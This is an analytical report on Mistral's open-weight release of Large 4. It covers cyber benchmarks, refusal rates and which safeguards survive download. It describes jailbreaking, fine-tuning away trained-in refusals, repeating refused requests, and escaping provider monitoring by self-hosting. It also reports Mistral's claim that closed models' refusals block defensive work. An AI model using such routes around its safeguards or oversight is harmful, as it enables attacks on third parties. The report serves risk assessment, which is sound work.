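# The open release of Mistral Large 4 and the risk of cyber misuse

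## What Mistral released and why it raised concern

Mistral Large 4 is a large language model from the French company Mistral. It takes in text and images, writes text and computer code, and has about a trillion parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Mistral released it as a public online preview on 6 October 2026 and made the model itself available for anyone to download on 29 October. The company had trained it partly for cybersecurity work, so it can find flaws in software, show that they are real and repair them. Attackers also need to find flaws and confirm that they are real, so the same tool can help them.

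Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who both came from Meta. The company has published models for download since its first one came out later that year (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Large 4 continues that practice, but it is also the largest model Mistral has made, and the company has marketed it heavily to security teams.

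### Open weights, self-hosting and dual use

A developer that releases a model with *open weights* publishes its trained parameters, also called weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. This is less than full open source, because the developer may keep the training data and code private. Liesenfeld (2025) complained that Mistral had released the weights of the previous model, Mistral Large 3, but not its training data, and that outsiders therefore could not evaluate the model properly.

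Most leading models instead reach their users through *API access*. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back, while the weights stay on those computers. Because the developer handles every request, it can filter requests, check who holds an account, watch for suspicious patterns and ban people. These *provider-side controls* are not part of the weights.

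*Self-hosting* means running a downloaded model on hardware the user controls. Dotson (2026) writes in *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4* that self-hosting appeals to companies because they can keep the model behind their own firewalls and give it sensitive data without exposing that data to the cloud or to outsiders.

Two kinds of training are relevant to Large 4. In *reinforcement learning*, a model gets feedback on its attempts at a task and learns to favour the approaches that work. For a programming task, the feedback might be whether the code passes its tests. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on new data. A bank might fine-tune a model on its own software so that the model handles that software better. Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, and this can also change its *trained-in refusals*, meaning its tendency to decline harmful requests.

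A capability is *dual use* when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Suppose someone reports that an image viewer mishandles a certain kind of malformed file. To check the report, the program's maintainer builds such a file and opens it in a test environment, where the program crashes. This is called *vulnerability reproduction*. The maintainer can then write a patch and use the file to check that the crash has gone away. An attacker who reads the same report can build the same file, then try to turn the crash into control of machines whose owners have not installed the patch. Both people do the same work up to the crash, so a model asked to help with it may be unable to distinguish the maintainer's request from the attacker's.

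When Mistral announced the preview, it used this task to argue for its model. The company wrote that defending software "often starts with proving that a flaw is real" and that the safety filters of closed models can block that work. The argument is reasonable but limited, and in making it Mistral also concedes that other developers have chosen to restrict this skill.

### From preview to download

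On 6 October Mistral made Large 4 available through its API but held back the weights. "Open weights are coming soon," the company wrote in its *Changelog*. According to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'*, Mistral planned to publish them on 27 October, after roughly three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities. In *Mistral Large 4* (2026), dated 9 October, the French site Le Recul objected to the word "open" for a model that nobody could yet download. It counted six uses of "open-weight" in the announcement and pointed out that Mistral's technical documentation still listed both the weights and the licence as "Coming soon".

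For those three weeks, Large 4 was available only through an API, and Mistral ran it with two levels of restriction. The general public got a moderated version. Security companies, vetted partners and state authorities got what Mistral described as the same model with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities" so that they could red-team it, which means deliberately attacking or misusing a system to find its weak points. This is a form of *vetted access*, in which a developer gives the less restricted model only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Since Mistral called it the same model, the difference was presumably mostly in the service around the weights, though the company did not explain what "expanded" meant.

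The testers' identities are only partly public. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, noted that Mistral described the early testers only as governments and enterprises. In its release post, Mistral said it had worked with leading cybersecurity vendors to test how well the model reproduces and patches vulnerabilities in real-world environments, and it included endorsements from some of them. For example, the consulting firm Booz Allen reported that Large 4 matched other leading models at detecting vulnerabilities in source code on its internal benchmark. Such endorsements are evidence that the model is useful, but they are little evidence of how it behaves when someone tries to use it for harm, which is what red-teaming is supposed to find out.

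The model also changed while people were testing it. Mistral continued reinforcement learning for three more weeks, guided by customer feedback, which raised the model's score on one test of coding agents from 28% to 41%. It also added low and medium reasoning modes because early users wanted more control over how long the model reasons. These changes affect how far the testing can be relied on. A government laboratory that finished its work in the second week of October had examined a weaker model than the one Mistral published. Testers may have received newer versions, but it is unclear from Mistral's two announcements how much of the red-teaming covered the final weights.

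Mistral uploaded the weights on 29 October to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and merve (2026) posted *Welcome Le Chonk* there the same day. The release came two days after the date Franzen had reported, but still by the "end of the month", as Mistral had publicly promised. Mistral published a compressed version alongside the full one, and other people soon made their own. Unsloth's *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF*, for example, is a converted copy on the same site for use with llama.cpp, a popular free program for running models locally. Copies like this one would remain available even if Mistral deleted its own page.

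### What "active" parameters are

Mistral says in its documentation that the model has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, or about a twentieth, are active.

Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of it consists of blocks called experts, and it uses only a few of them for each token, a piece of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Maier (2026) explains in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that Large 4 sends each token through 4 of its 128 experts, plus one shared expert that handles every token. The parameters used to process a given token are called active parameters.

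Some accounts of the release give 52 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion. Both figures are right, because the higher one includes the embedding and output layers, which turn tokens into numbers at the start and numbers back into tokens at the end.

The computation per token depends on the 49 billion active parameters, which makes the model fairly fast and inexpensive to run for its size. But all 1.05 trillion parameters must be held in memory, because any expert might be needed next. At four bits per parameter, a common level of compression, the weights alone fill more than 500 gigabytes. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, the standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips, and the compressed version needs four chips of the same generation. Cornelißen concludes that most teams would need a data centre or a hosting company to host the model themselves.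 Anyone can download it for free, but someone with only a gaming computer will not get much use out of it. A company, a government or a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent the hardware.

### The licence

Mistral published the weights under the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License. Cornelißen describes it as an adapted MIT licence, a software licence that lets people do nearly anything with a work as long as they pass on the licence notice. Under Mistral's version, people may use, modify, further train and redistribute the model for commercial or non-commercial purposes.

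The second paragraph makes an exception for firms that run a "Model as a Service" business, either themselves or through an affiliate. They need a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. A business counts as "Model as a Service" if outsiders reach the model through an API or a hosted endpoint and have substantial control over the inputs, the parameters or the training data. The term doesn't cover products with the model built into particular functions, such as accounting software that uses Large 4 to summarise invoices, or services that merely forward requests to a model that somebody else operates. Internal use is free in any case.

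Cornelißen points out that the licence does not define when customers have "meaningful control over the inputs", so it is unclear how it applies to products that let customers type almost anything. A company building such a product would be wise to ask Mistral first.

Mistral released earlier models on different terms. Large 3 came under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence with no such exception. Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for an earlier model, withheld all rights from companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The Large 4 licence has no revenue threshold, so a large manufacturer can use the model freely, while a small hosting firm needs an agreement with Mistral.

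These terms all concern money. Cornelißen reports no clause that forbids using the model for attacks, and writes that Mistral places no further conditions on ordinary products and that people who pass the weights on need only include the licence notice. This is a journalist's summary, so such a clause may still exist, but it would probably do little to deter criminals, who are already breaking the law. Hosting companies have to negotiate with Mistral, which could in principle ask them to screen customers or monitor use as part of the deal. Mistral has no comparable leverage over people who download the weights and run them privately.

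Mistral's documentation page *Model weights* described earlier releases as "not tuned for safety" and left moderation to users. For Large 4, however, the company advertises "built-in guardrails" that distinguish defensive requests from malicious ones. These guardrails are included in the download, unlike the moderation on Mistral's own service.

### The reaction and the concern

Public discussion was modest and came mainly from the trade press and individual commentators, though a few general news organisations also covered the release. Reuters ran a short report, which Deccan Chronicle published in India as *Mistral AI Publicly Releases Large 4, Targets Cybersecurity Users* (2026). Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) promised companies "more control over their cybersecurity" in the rest of its headline. Most of the coverage dealt with benchmark scores, prices,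 hardware and Europe's independence from American and Chinese suppliers. Misuse was mentioned only in passing, if at all. Franzen called cybersecurity the "most strategically charged" of the model's intended uses, and Cornelißen raised the risk of attacks near the end of a long article about licensing and cost. The reasons for concern therefore have to come from the facts of the release rather than from the public reaction.

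The concern is that Mistral trained a model for security work and then released it in a form that lets people use it without the company's oversight or control. During the preview, a request to break into somebody's network had to pass through Mistral's servers, where the company could block it and close the account. A request to a self-hosted copy never reaches Mistral. Cornelißen reports that Mistral had observed since the preview that the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier, and that it intended to tighten the protections over the coming months, but it still published the weights. People who self-host get the tighter protections only if they choose to install a newer version, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old one. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". Stock was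 reassuring banks and manufacturers that worry about losing a supplier, but this also means Mistral cannot cut off users who misuse the model.

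## Reading the cyber capability scores

Mistral's inability to cut off people who misuse Large 4 matters more if the model is good at security work. To show that it is, Mistral relies mainly on three scores: 51% on the Cyber Index, 82% on one of the tests in that index, and 93% on Cybench, an older test. Only the 51% is for the model that people can download. Mistral reported the other two for the preview on 6 October, before three more weeks of training. The released model would probably do at least as well on both tests.

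### The Cyber Index

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, launched the Cyber Index on 25 September, less than two weeks before the preview. It designed the index for people choosing a model to support an in-house security team, so the tasks are defensive. The model gets the source code of real software and has to find, confirm and repair flaws in it. It does not have to build a working exploit, which is a program or input that an attacker can use to take advantage of a flaw, for example to control the machine.

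The index combines three tests. In CWE-Bench-AA, the model gets an open-source project and a description of an area of concern. It has to find the vulnerability there and patch it without breaking the project's legitimate functions. The 120 tasks cover every category in the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of security risks in web applications. DeepsecBench-AA tests only whether the model can find flaws. Artificial Analysis checks the model's findings against a set of expert-confirmed vulnerabilities in open-source applications. The companies Collinear AI and Vercel contributed these two tests and keep the tasks private, so developers can't easily train on them.

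The third test, CyberGym-E2E-AA, covers the whole sequence of discovering, reproducing and patching a flaw. All its tasks involve memory-safety flaws in C or C++ programs. These are mistakes in how a program uses memory, and they can crash the program or let an attacker take it over.

### The test behind the 82%

According to Mistral's announcement, the 82% test asks the model to reproduce a real vulnerability in open-source software and then patch it. This must be CyberGym-E2E-AA, because neither of the other two tests includes reproduction, and Mistral labels one of its charts "CyberGym-E2E".

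The tasks come from *CyberGym-E2E*, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, with 920 real vulnerabilities in 139 open-source projects. Artificial Analysis uses 131 of these vulnerabilities, each from a different project. A score of 82% means about 107 successes, and with so few tasks, luck alone could move the score by several points. The vulnerabilities come from existing records, so a model may have seen some of the fixes during training.

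Reproduction is fairly easy to grade, because the program either crashes or doesn't, but patches are harder. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports research showing that AI tools can stop a crash without fixing the underlying bug, and that benchmark scores often don't reflect this. In the earlier image viewer example, a bad patch might pass the test by rejecting the one malformed file in the report, but still mishandle a slightly different file.

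In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password asked two closed models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to repair six serious and complex vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route to exploitation and caused no unwanted change in the program's behaviour. Both models had a low success rate. The models often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added checks that satisfied the tests without fixing the cause.

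The study used only six flaws, all of them difficult, and did not test Large 4. The same weakness in grading could still inflate the 82%, but only the repair half of that result, which matters to defenders. Attackers don't need to patch flaws, so a lower repair score would do little to ease concerns about misuse.

The test also covers a limited part of security work. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security firm depthfirst, calls CyberGym-E2E far more representative of real security work than the earlier benchmark from the group that built it, but notes that it covers a limited range of programming languages and types of flaw. A model could do very well on memory errors in C and still be poor at finding a login flaw that lets the wrong person in.

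### Why Claude and GPT-6 score near zero

Mistral called its 82% score "the highest of any model". It also reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on the same test because they refuse to do the task.

A score like this is the product of two quantities:

score = share of tasks attempted × success rate on attempted tasks

Suppose a model attempts 10 of 1,000 tasks, refuses the rest, and solves 8, for a score of 0.8%. A model that attempts all 1,000 and solves 8 gets the same score. But the first model solves 80% of the tasks it attempts, so it is very good at the work and could be dangerous in the hands of someone who found a way around its refusals.

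A high score is easier to interpret. Neither quantity can exceed 100%, so a model that scores 82% must have attempted at least 82% of the tasks and succeeded in at least 82% of its attempts. The Large 4 preview was therefore both willing and skilled. But its score gives no reason to think that it is more skilled than Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, and for OpenAI's models there is direct evidence to the contrary. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks and defence) that the UK's AI Security Institute has built.

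Maier makes the same criticism of Mistral's result, calling it partly a measure of refusal policy. Artificial Analysis charts safety blocks separately from successes, so readers can see which models refused, but the refusals still lower the overall scores of closed models. If the three tests count equally, a model that refuses everything in one of them cannot score above 67% on the index, however capable it is.

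Whether this is a fault depends on what the reader wants to know. The combined score is right for a security team, because a model that refuses is no help to them. Skill matters more to someone worried about misuse, because people who have a model's weights may be able to remove its refusals.

### The ranking among open models

Open models make for a fairer comparison than the closed ones that refuse. When Mistral released the weights, it published this comparison on the Cyber Index:

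| Open model | Cyber Index score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 56% |
| Mistral Large 4 (final release) | 51% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 50% |
| Kimi K3 | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 36% |
| Beam 1.0 | 34% |

On the same day, Pierre Stock told Nolan that Large 4 was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding". Mistral's own chart contradicts the claim about cyber. Two Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, score five or six points higher than Large 4, and its one-point lead over GLM-5.3 Flash is too small to mean much. Mistral also claims in the summary at the top of its release post that Large 4 leads open models in "defensive security", but a chart in the same post ranks it third.

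Stock may have been thinking of the 82% test. If the three tests count equally and the released model did at least as well as the preview on CyberGym-E2E-AA, then it averaged at most about 36% on the other two. That would explain how a model with the top score on one test could come third overall. It would also mean Large 4 is considerably better at memory errors in C and C++ than at the other kinds of work in the index.

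Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had made a more careful claim on the day of the preview. He told a conference in Abu Dhabi that the model beat Chinese rivals in specific areas, particularly cybersecurity (Kitson, 2026, *Mistral says new AI model outperforms Chinese competitors*). The DeepSeek version in the chart is labelled "1017", which probably stands for 17 October, so it may not have been available when Mensch spoke, but it was available when Stock made his claim.

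Mistral's narrower claim, that the preview led open models from outside China "by a wide margin", fits the chart much better. *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026), published by the French trade publication LeMagIT, concluded that Artificial Analysis's tests confirmed Mistral's claims about cybersecurity but exposed weaknesses in programming. Large 4 is clearly among the stronger open models on this index, but it is not the strongest.

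### Cybench

Cybench consists of 40 exercises from "capture the flag" competitions. The organisers hide a piece of text, the flag, behind a puzzle or inside a deliberately vulnerable program, and a competitor succeeds by recovering it. Grading is simple because the flag is either right or wrong. The preview's score of 93% means it solved 37 of the 40 exercises.

These exercises were once hard for AI. Stanford AIMS Lab lists one cryptography exercise, from a 2023 competition, with a solve rate of 10% across the models in its records, which include Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1. But a model that solves 37 of 40 is close to the maximum score, and the three remaining exercises can't show much about how it compares with its current rivals. Competitors also often post their solutions online after an event, and those solutions can end up in training data.

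This has become a common problem. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Researchers have responded with tests set in more realistic environments, where models carry out longer operations such as working their way into a restricted network. Cybench is good evidence that Large 4 has absorbed a lot of standard security knowledge, but it can't show whether the model could carry out such an operation.

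### What outsiders have found

Large 4's weakest result comes from a test in which models do not see the source code. BB Arena (2026) runs each model as an autonomous agent against 100 private "labs", practice websites and web services with real kinds of vulnerability. Each lab has four stages, from the first break to the end of a chain of steps, and counts as solved only if the agent proves it completed all four. A model gets one attempt and one retry.

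In the results of 25 November, Large 4 solved 3 of the 100 labs and ranked 19th of 20 configurations, ahead of only the small Claude Haiku 5.5. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21, one fewer than the leader, Claude Opus 5. MiMo V2.6 Pro solved 12, and GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash solved 8 each. Large 4 did somewhat better on partial progress, completing 80 of the 400 stages against 168 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but still ranked 19th.

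Refusals do not explain this result. BB Arena recorded none for Large 4, which attempted the labs and mostly failed. Configurations that safety refusals stop in more than 10 labs are left out of the ranking, which removed 11 of the 31 tested. BB Arena's operator also sells labs for training AI models, so it has a commercial reason to show that current models struggle without such training. That could affect how hard the labs are, but it is a less convincing explanation for why Large 4 did worse than other open models on the same labs.

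Other tests rank the models differently. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 first among open models on an index from the research group Epoch AI, while Artificial Analysis has it near the bottom of the seven in Mistral's chart. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Epoch built its index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can construct exploits, but Artificial Analysis leaves exploits out. A model that is good at one kind of security work evidently isn't always good at another.

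No government body was known to have published a test of Large 4 by early December 2026. State authorities had access to the preview, so some may have tested it privately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results for two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and planned to test Kimi K3 in the same way. Its shorter tasks range from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those that need an expert, and cover both finding and exploiting flaws. It also runs models on simulated networks. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. A comparable result for Large 4 from AISI, its American counterpart CAISI or a French agency would be more useful than another score from Mistral.

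LeMagIT reports that Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms company Orange, intends to test the model in depth. Booz Allen's favourable result was for "recall", the share of the real flaws in some code that a model finds. Recall does not count false alarms, so a model that flags nearly everything can have high recall and still waste a security team's time.

### How Mistral trained it for security

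Mistral has published little about this part of the training. It used reinforcement learning in the same training environment that it offers to customers as Mistral Forge. In its preview post, Mistral promised more details about its post-training methods, which are used after a model has learned from a large body of general data.

Security tasks suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check whether a program crashes and whether a patch stops the crash. Developers commonly start with easier tasks and move on to harder ones, because a model that always fails gets little useful feedback. Mistral may well have done the same, but that is a guess.

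The pattern of scores suggests that Mistral gave security special attention. Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the preview had its best result on a cyber test but trailed open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. On the Cyber Index, the released model is ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

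The model scored 82% on CyberGym-E2E but solved only 3 of BB Arena's labs. This may be because Mistral's training tasks resembled those in CyberGym-E2E, which would have given the model a lot of practice at one kind of problem. But the gap does not prove this, because the tests also differ in other ways, including the type of software, access to source code and the length of the task. Mistral says the model's skills go beyond its explicit training, and that in internal tests it was useful for analysing malware, prioritising vulnerabilities and writing rules that detect attacks. The announcement gives no scores for those tasks.

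### From a test score to an attack

Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. As Epoch AI points out, an attacker must also design an exploit that uses it. Even a working exploit may only get the attacker onto one machine. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) divides an attack on a network into seven stages, including gaining a foothold, stealing credentials and moving to other machines before reaching the final objective. The Cyber Index covers work that could help an attacker get in, but none of the later stages.

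A defended network also differs from a benchmark, where the model can crash a program any number of times without anyone noticing. On a real network, failed attempts may set off alarms, the administrators may already have installed the patch, and a stolen password may be useless without a second form of identification. Attackers often lack the source code too, but this is less of an obstacle than it sounds because much commercial software contains open-source components that anyone can read.

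For these reasons, a high score on the Cyber Index can exaggerate what a model would achieve in an attack, but tests can also understate it. Booz Allen argues that "evaluating models in isolation materially understates the risk", because attackers combine a model with tools and with software that directs its work. The firm sells cybersecurity services and so benefits if the threat looks serious, but the point is sound. BB Arena runs every model in the same standard software, and a skilled operator who built better software around Large 4 would probably complete more than 3 labs with it.

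Many attackers also don't need a model to do anything difficult. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026), a post for security practitioners, argues that real attacks are much simpler than most competition exercises, because criminals want easy money and can still get it by exploiting flaws that are years old. Sanabria considers it well established that attackers use AI to improve phishing messages and clone websites. Neither the Cyber Index nor Cybench tests models on these tasks.

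## Checking which safeguards last after download

Whether Large 4 helps an attacker depends on both its skill and its willingness to comply. Mistral trained the model to refuse some requests, and on its own service the company can add filters, monitoring and bans. A downloaded copy has only the trained refusals, so Mistral's case that it can release the weights safely depends heavily on how well the refusals work and how long they last.

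### The 96.6% refusal rate

When it published the weights, Mistral reported that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, "the highest we measure among open models". Its chart compares the preview and the final release with four other models. The last column below shows how many requests would get past the model's refusals at each rate.

| Open model | Refusal rate | Not refused, per 1,000 requests |
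|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 (final release) | 96.6% | 34 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 95% | 50 |
| Kimi K3 | 94% | 60 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% | 130 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 84% | 160 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51% | 490 |

Mistral compared Large 4 with different models in this chart than in its Cyber Index chart, and only Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 appear in both. This chart gives no refusal rates for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which beat Large 4 on the Cyber Index, so it can't show whether Large 4 refuses more often than the open models that are best at this kind of security work.

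An average refusal rate does not show which 34 requests in 1,000 the model failed to refuse. They might be mild, such as a request for a general explanation of how a type of malware works, or they might all belong to one serious category that the model rarely refuses.

The consistency of the refusals also matters. If the model had an independent 96.6% chance of refusing each attempt, someone who repeated a request 20 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer (0.966^20 ≈ 0.5). If it instead always refused the same 966 requests and always answered the same 34, repeating a refused request would achieve nothing. Real models probably fall somewhere in between. Mistral could notice 20 refusals in a row on its own service, but it can't see what happens on a self-hosted copy.

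### What the three tests contain

The 96.6% is an average over what Mistral calls the "cyber-related prompts" of three public tests: JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. All three date from 2024, about two years before Mistral used them.

Chao, Debenedetti, Robey and colleagues (2024) built JailbreakBench to compare *jailbreaks*, ways of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. It has 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories, one of which is malware and hacking. It also has 100 harmless requests on similar subjects, which help show whether a model refuses too much.

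StrongREJECT, by Souly, Lu, Bowen and colleagues (2024), has 313 harmful requests in six categories. None of the categories is specifically about cybersecurity, so Mistral must have picked out the relevant requests itself. Many supposedly successful jailbreaks had produced vague or useless answers, so Souly and colleagues designed the test to grade how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as whether the model refused. A plain refusal rate only counts refusals, so some of the 34 answers in the example above might be useless.

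AgentHarm (Andriushchenko, Souly, Dziemian and colleagues, 2024) tests a model acting as an agent with simulated tools, such as a web search or an email account. It has 110 malicious tasks, or 440 counting variations, in 11 categories that include cybercrime. Many tasks need several steps, and the test also measures how many of them the agent completes. Of the three tests, this is the closest to how an attacker would use Large 4. AgentHarm found that leading models at the time went along with many of the tasks even without a jailbreak.

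Mistral's chart doesn't show how many prompts were used or how the company combined the tests. The number of prompts is probably small. JailbreakBench has only ten about malware and hacking, so if the three tests count equally, answering one of those ten would lower a model's overall average by 3.3 percentage points. That is more than Large 4's lead over Kimi K3 and nearly all of its shortfall from 100%. Large 4 clearly refuses these prompts far more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but its lead over Kimi K3 could depend on one or two answers.

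Another weakness is that the tests' prompts have been public for two years, so developers may have trained on them, deliberately or not. Familiarity alone can't explain a high score, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro's developers had the same opportunity and the model refused only about half the prompts. But a model may still recognise a well-known harmful prompt more reliably than a new one.

These prompts also tend to make the harmful purpose obvious, which a real attacker has no reason to do. Mistral says the guardrails distinguish defensive tasks from malicious ones. Large 4 does attempt the clearly defensive tasks in the Cyber Index and refuse most of the openly malicious prompts in the refusal tests, but neither result shows how it handles ambiguous requests.

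Vulnerability reproduction is the most important of these. Mistral trained Large 4 to do this work without "unnecessary refusals", so an attacker who asks for a crashing file in the same words as a maintainer may have no refusal to get around. The 96.6% is therefore little reassurance for this part of an attack.

### What Mistral saw during the preview

Mistral's release post also discusses misuse of the preview, but commentators have reported the passage differently. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news article *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак* ("A neural network for defence that can be used for attacks"), reports that Mistral's developers had noticed Large 4's potential to help with real attacks, but that the model refused attempts to attack live targets while the developers were monitoring requests. Cornelißen also reports that Mistral acknowledged the model could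 make attacks easier. Maier, however, writes that Mistral had "observed some cyber misuse in live traffic" and was adjusting its guardrails.

The accounts are compatible if Maier is counting attempts, since people who asked Large 4 to attack live systems were misusing it even if it refused. On this reading, Mistral acknowledged that the model might provide *uplift*, the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with the other tools available, and said that the model had refused the requests the company saw to attack live targets. Neither Antipov nor Maier reports that Large 4 helped anyone complete an attack or says how large the uplift might be.

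However, both writers are paraphrasing. Antipov links to the Italian edition of Mistral's post, so that account has probably been translated at least once. It is good enough evidence that Mistral saw a possible problem, but it isn't enough to establish whether the model refused every attempt.

Refusals by the public version of Mistral Large 4 are weaker evidence about the downloaded model than they seem. The public version was moderated, so some refusals may have come from Mistral's filters instead of the weights. Mistral could also count only the attacks it recognised. A request for a way into a named company's network is easy to spot, although the person asking might be a tester hired by that company. A request to find a flaw in a widely used program names no victim and may look like ordinary security research, even when the person asking plans to use the flaw in an attack.

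### Which safeguards survive

Mistral limits misuse on its own service in several ways, most of which depend on the company handling the request. The table shows what happens to each safeguard when someone downloads the weights.

| Safeguard | How it works on Mistral's service | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in refusals | The model declines requests it recognises as harmful | Present, but the user can remove them |
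| Input and output filters | Separate software blocks harmful requests or answers | Absent unless the user adds them |
| Account checks | Mistral can ask who customers are and what they want to do | Absent |
| Monitoring | Mistral can look for suspicious patterns across many requests | Absent unless the user sets it up |
| Bans | Mistral can close an account | Absent |
| Later corrections | Mistral can update the model for all its customers | Only if the user installs a new version |
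| Recall | Mistral can stop offering the model | Impossible |

Filters are separate from the model, so people can leave them out even when they are free. Mistral publishes a safety classifier, a small model that checks text and images against a policy written in ordinary language. It has 3 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, so it would add little to the cost of hosting Large 4. A company that wants to stop its staff from misusing the model could run the two together, but an attacker wouldn't install the classifier.

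Account checks can't work for long on a public download. A website might ask people to log in or explain their plans before downloading the files, but Mistral's licence allows anyone to redistribute them. Once one person shares a copy, others can get the model without going through the check.

Monitoring can catch misuse that refusals miss. Someone might ask for help with a login page in one conversation and with a list of stolen passwords in another, and each request might look harmless. A provider that sees both, or sees the same account asking about dozens of unrelated companies, has more reason to suspect an attack and can ban the account. Mistral also used monitoring to learn about attempted misuse during the preview, but it can't monitor self-hosted copies. If reports of misuse fell after 29 October, people could have been misusing the model less, or they could have moved to copies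 Mistral couldn't see.

Another company that hosts the model can restore some of these controls. Because the hardware is expensive, many users will send their requests to a hosting firm, which can filter and monitor them as Mistral does. But someone who rents bare machines and installs the weights there is running a private copy. The firm that owns the machines may know who is paying but not what they ask the model.

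Provider-side controls are also imperfect. Mistral argued in its preview announcement that "threat actors increasingly jailbreak those same models", meaning the closed ones, to support attacks. If so, keeping a model behind an API does not keep it from attackers, but it still gives the provider considerably more control than publishing the model, which leaves almost none. A provider can fix a jailbreak it discovers for every customer at once and ban the people who used it, but a jailbreak that works on a published version of Large 4 will keep working on that version.

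### Why publication cannot be undone

Model weights are files that can be copied exactly. People can run them without Mistral's permission or a connection to its servers, so the company cannot turn them off. Even if Hugging Face removed every copy on its site, people could keep using copies they had already saved.

Mistral has published models this way from the start. It released its first, Mistral 7B, by posting a link to a torrent, which lets people who have a file send pieces of it directly to one another, so no central website has to stay online. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* reported that the "unmoderated" model would readily tell users how to commit murder. Large 4 has much stronger refusals but is no easier to delete once people have downloaded it.

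Mistral 7B takes up about 15 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on an ordinary laptop. Large 4 takes up more than 30 times as much space even when compressed, so fewer people will keep a copy out of curiosity. But the number of copies hardly matters as long as some remain available, and Unsloth, which has more than 38,000 followers on Hugging Face, hosts one of the converted versions.

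Tests done after the release can't change the decision to release. Suppose a government laboratory found in December that Large 4 was unusually good at some dangerous task. Mistral could warn software maintainers, restrict its own service and hold back the next model, but people with the October weights could keep using them. If the laboratory had found this during the preview, Mistral could still have delayed or cancelled the release.

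The danger from a fixed set of weights can also change over time. It may grow as people build better tools around the model or train it further, and shrink as maintainers repair the flaws it can find and newer models make it less useful by comparison. Mistral has no control over the added tools and training, and plays only a small part in the repairs and the development of newer models.

Permanence also helps defenders. Mistral argues that losing access to a model during a security incident can be a serious risk, and a company with its own copy avoids that risk.

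### What the refusal rate leaves out

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while leaving most of its skills intact. Maier therefore objects that Mistral's refusal figures, including the 96.6%, do not measure how the model behaves after someone deliberately changes its weights. The tests used the model as Mistral made it, but an attacker can modify it first.

Maier writes that "anyone who wants to" can fine-tune the safety training away. This somewhat overstates how easy it is, since fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model takes expensive hardware and some expertise. But Maier's objection holds as long as at least one capable group is willing to make and publish a modified copy, which people without the hardware and expertise could then use.

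The refusal rate is still useful because it describes how the model behaves by default, which is how most people will use it, including customers of Mistral's service and employees of companies that host their own copy. Refusals may also deter people who want to do harm but won't go to much trouble. But the rate doesn't measure how much protection remains against a determined group with money and technical skill, the kind most likely to be able to run the model privately.

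A developer can measure this by removing the refusals from its own model before release and testing how well the changed version performs harmful tasks, as OpenAI did in 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss. Mistral is not known to have published a similar test for Large 4. Its refusal chart covers only the unmodified preview and release versions.

Outside testers may have come closest to such a test when they privately used the preview with reduced moderation. But reduced moderation doesn't necessarily mean the trained-in refusals were removed, and unless the testers publish their findings, the public can't tell how thoroughly they tested the model.

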